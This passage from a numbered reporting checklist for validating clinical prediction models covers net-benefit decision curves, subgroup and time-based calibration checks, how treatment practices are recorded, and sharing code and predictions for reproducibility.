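9. **Net benefit.** For each decision, plot it over the chosen range of thresholds, together with treating everyone, treating no one and any model already in use. If the researchers recalibrated the model, show the results before and after.
10. **Subgroups and calendar time.** Repeat the calibration curves for a few groups chosen in advance, and plot the O:E ratio by quarter or year.
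11. **Treatment.** Describe how clinicians treated patients when the researchers collected the data, and whether they could see the model's predictions. Say how the hospital will check that patients do better once staff use the model.
12. **Reproducibility.** Share the analysis code and, where privacy rules allow, each test patient's predicted probabilities and outcome, so that others can calculate SCE with different bins or net benefit at a different threshold.
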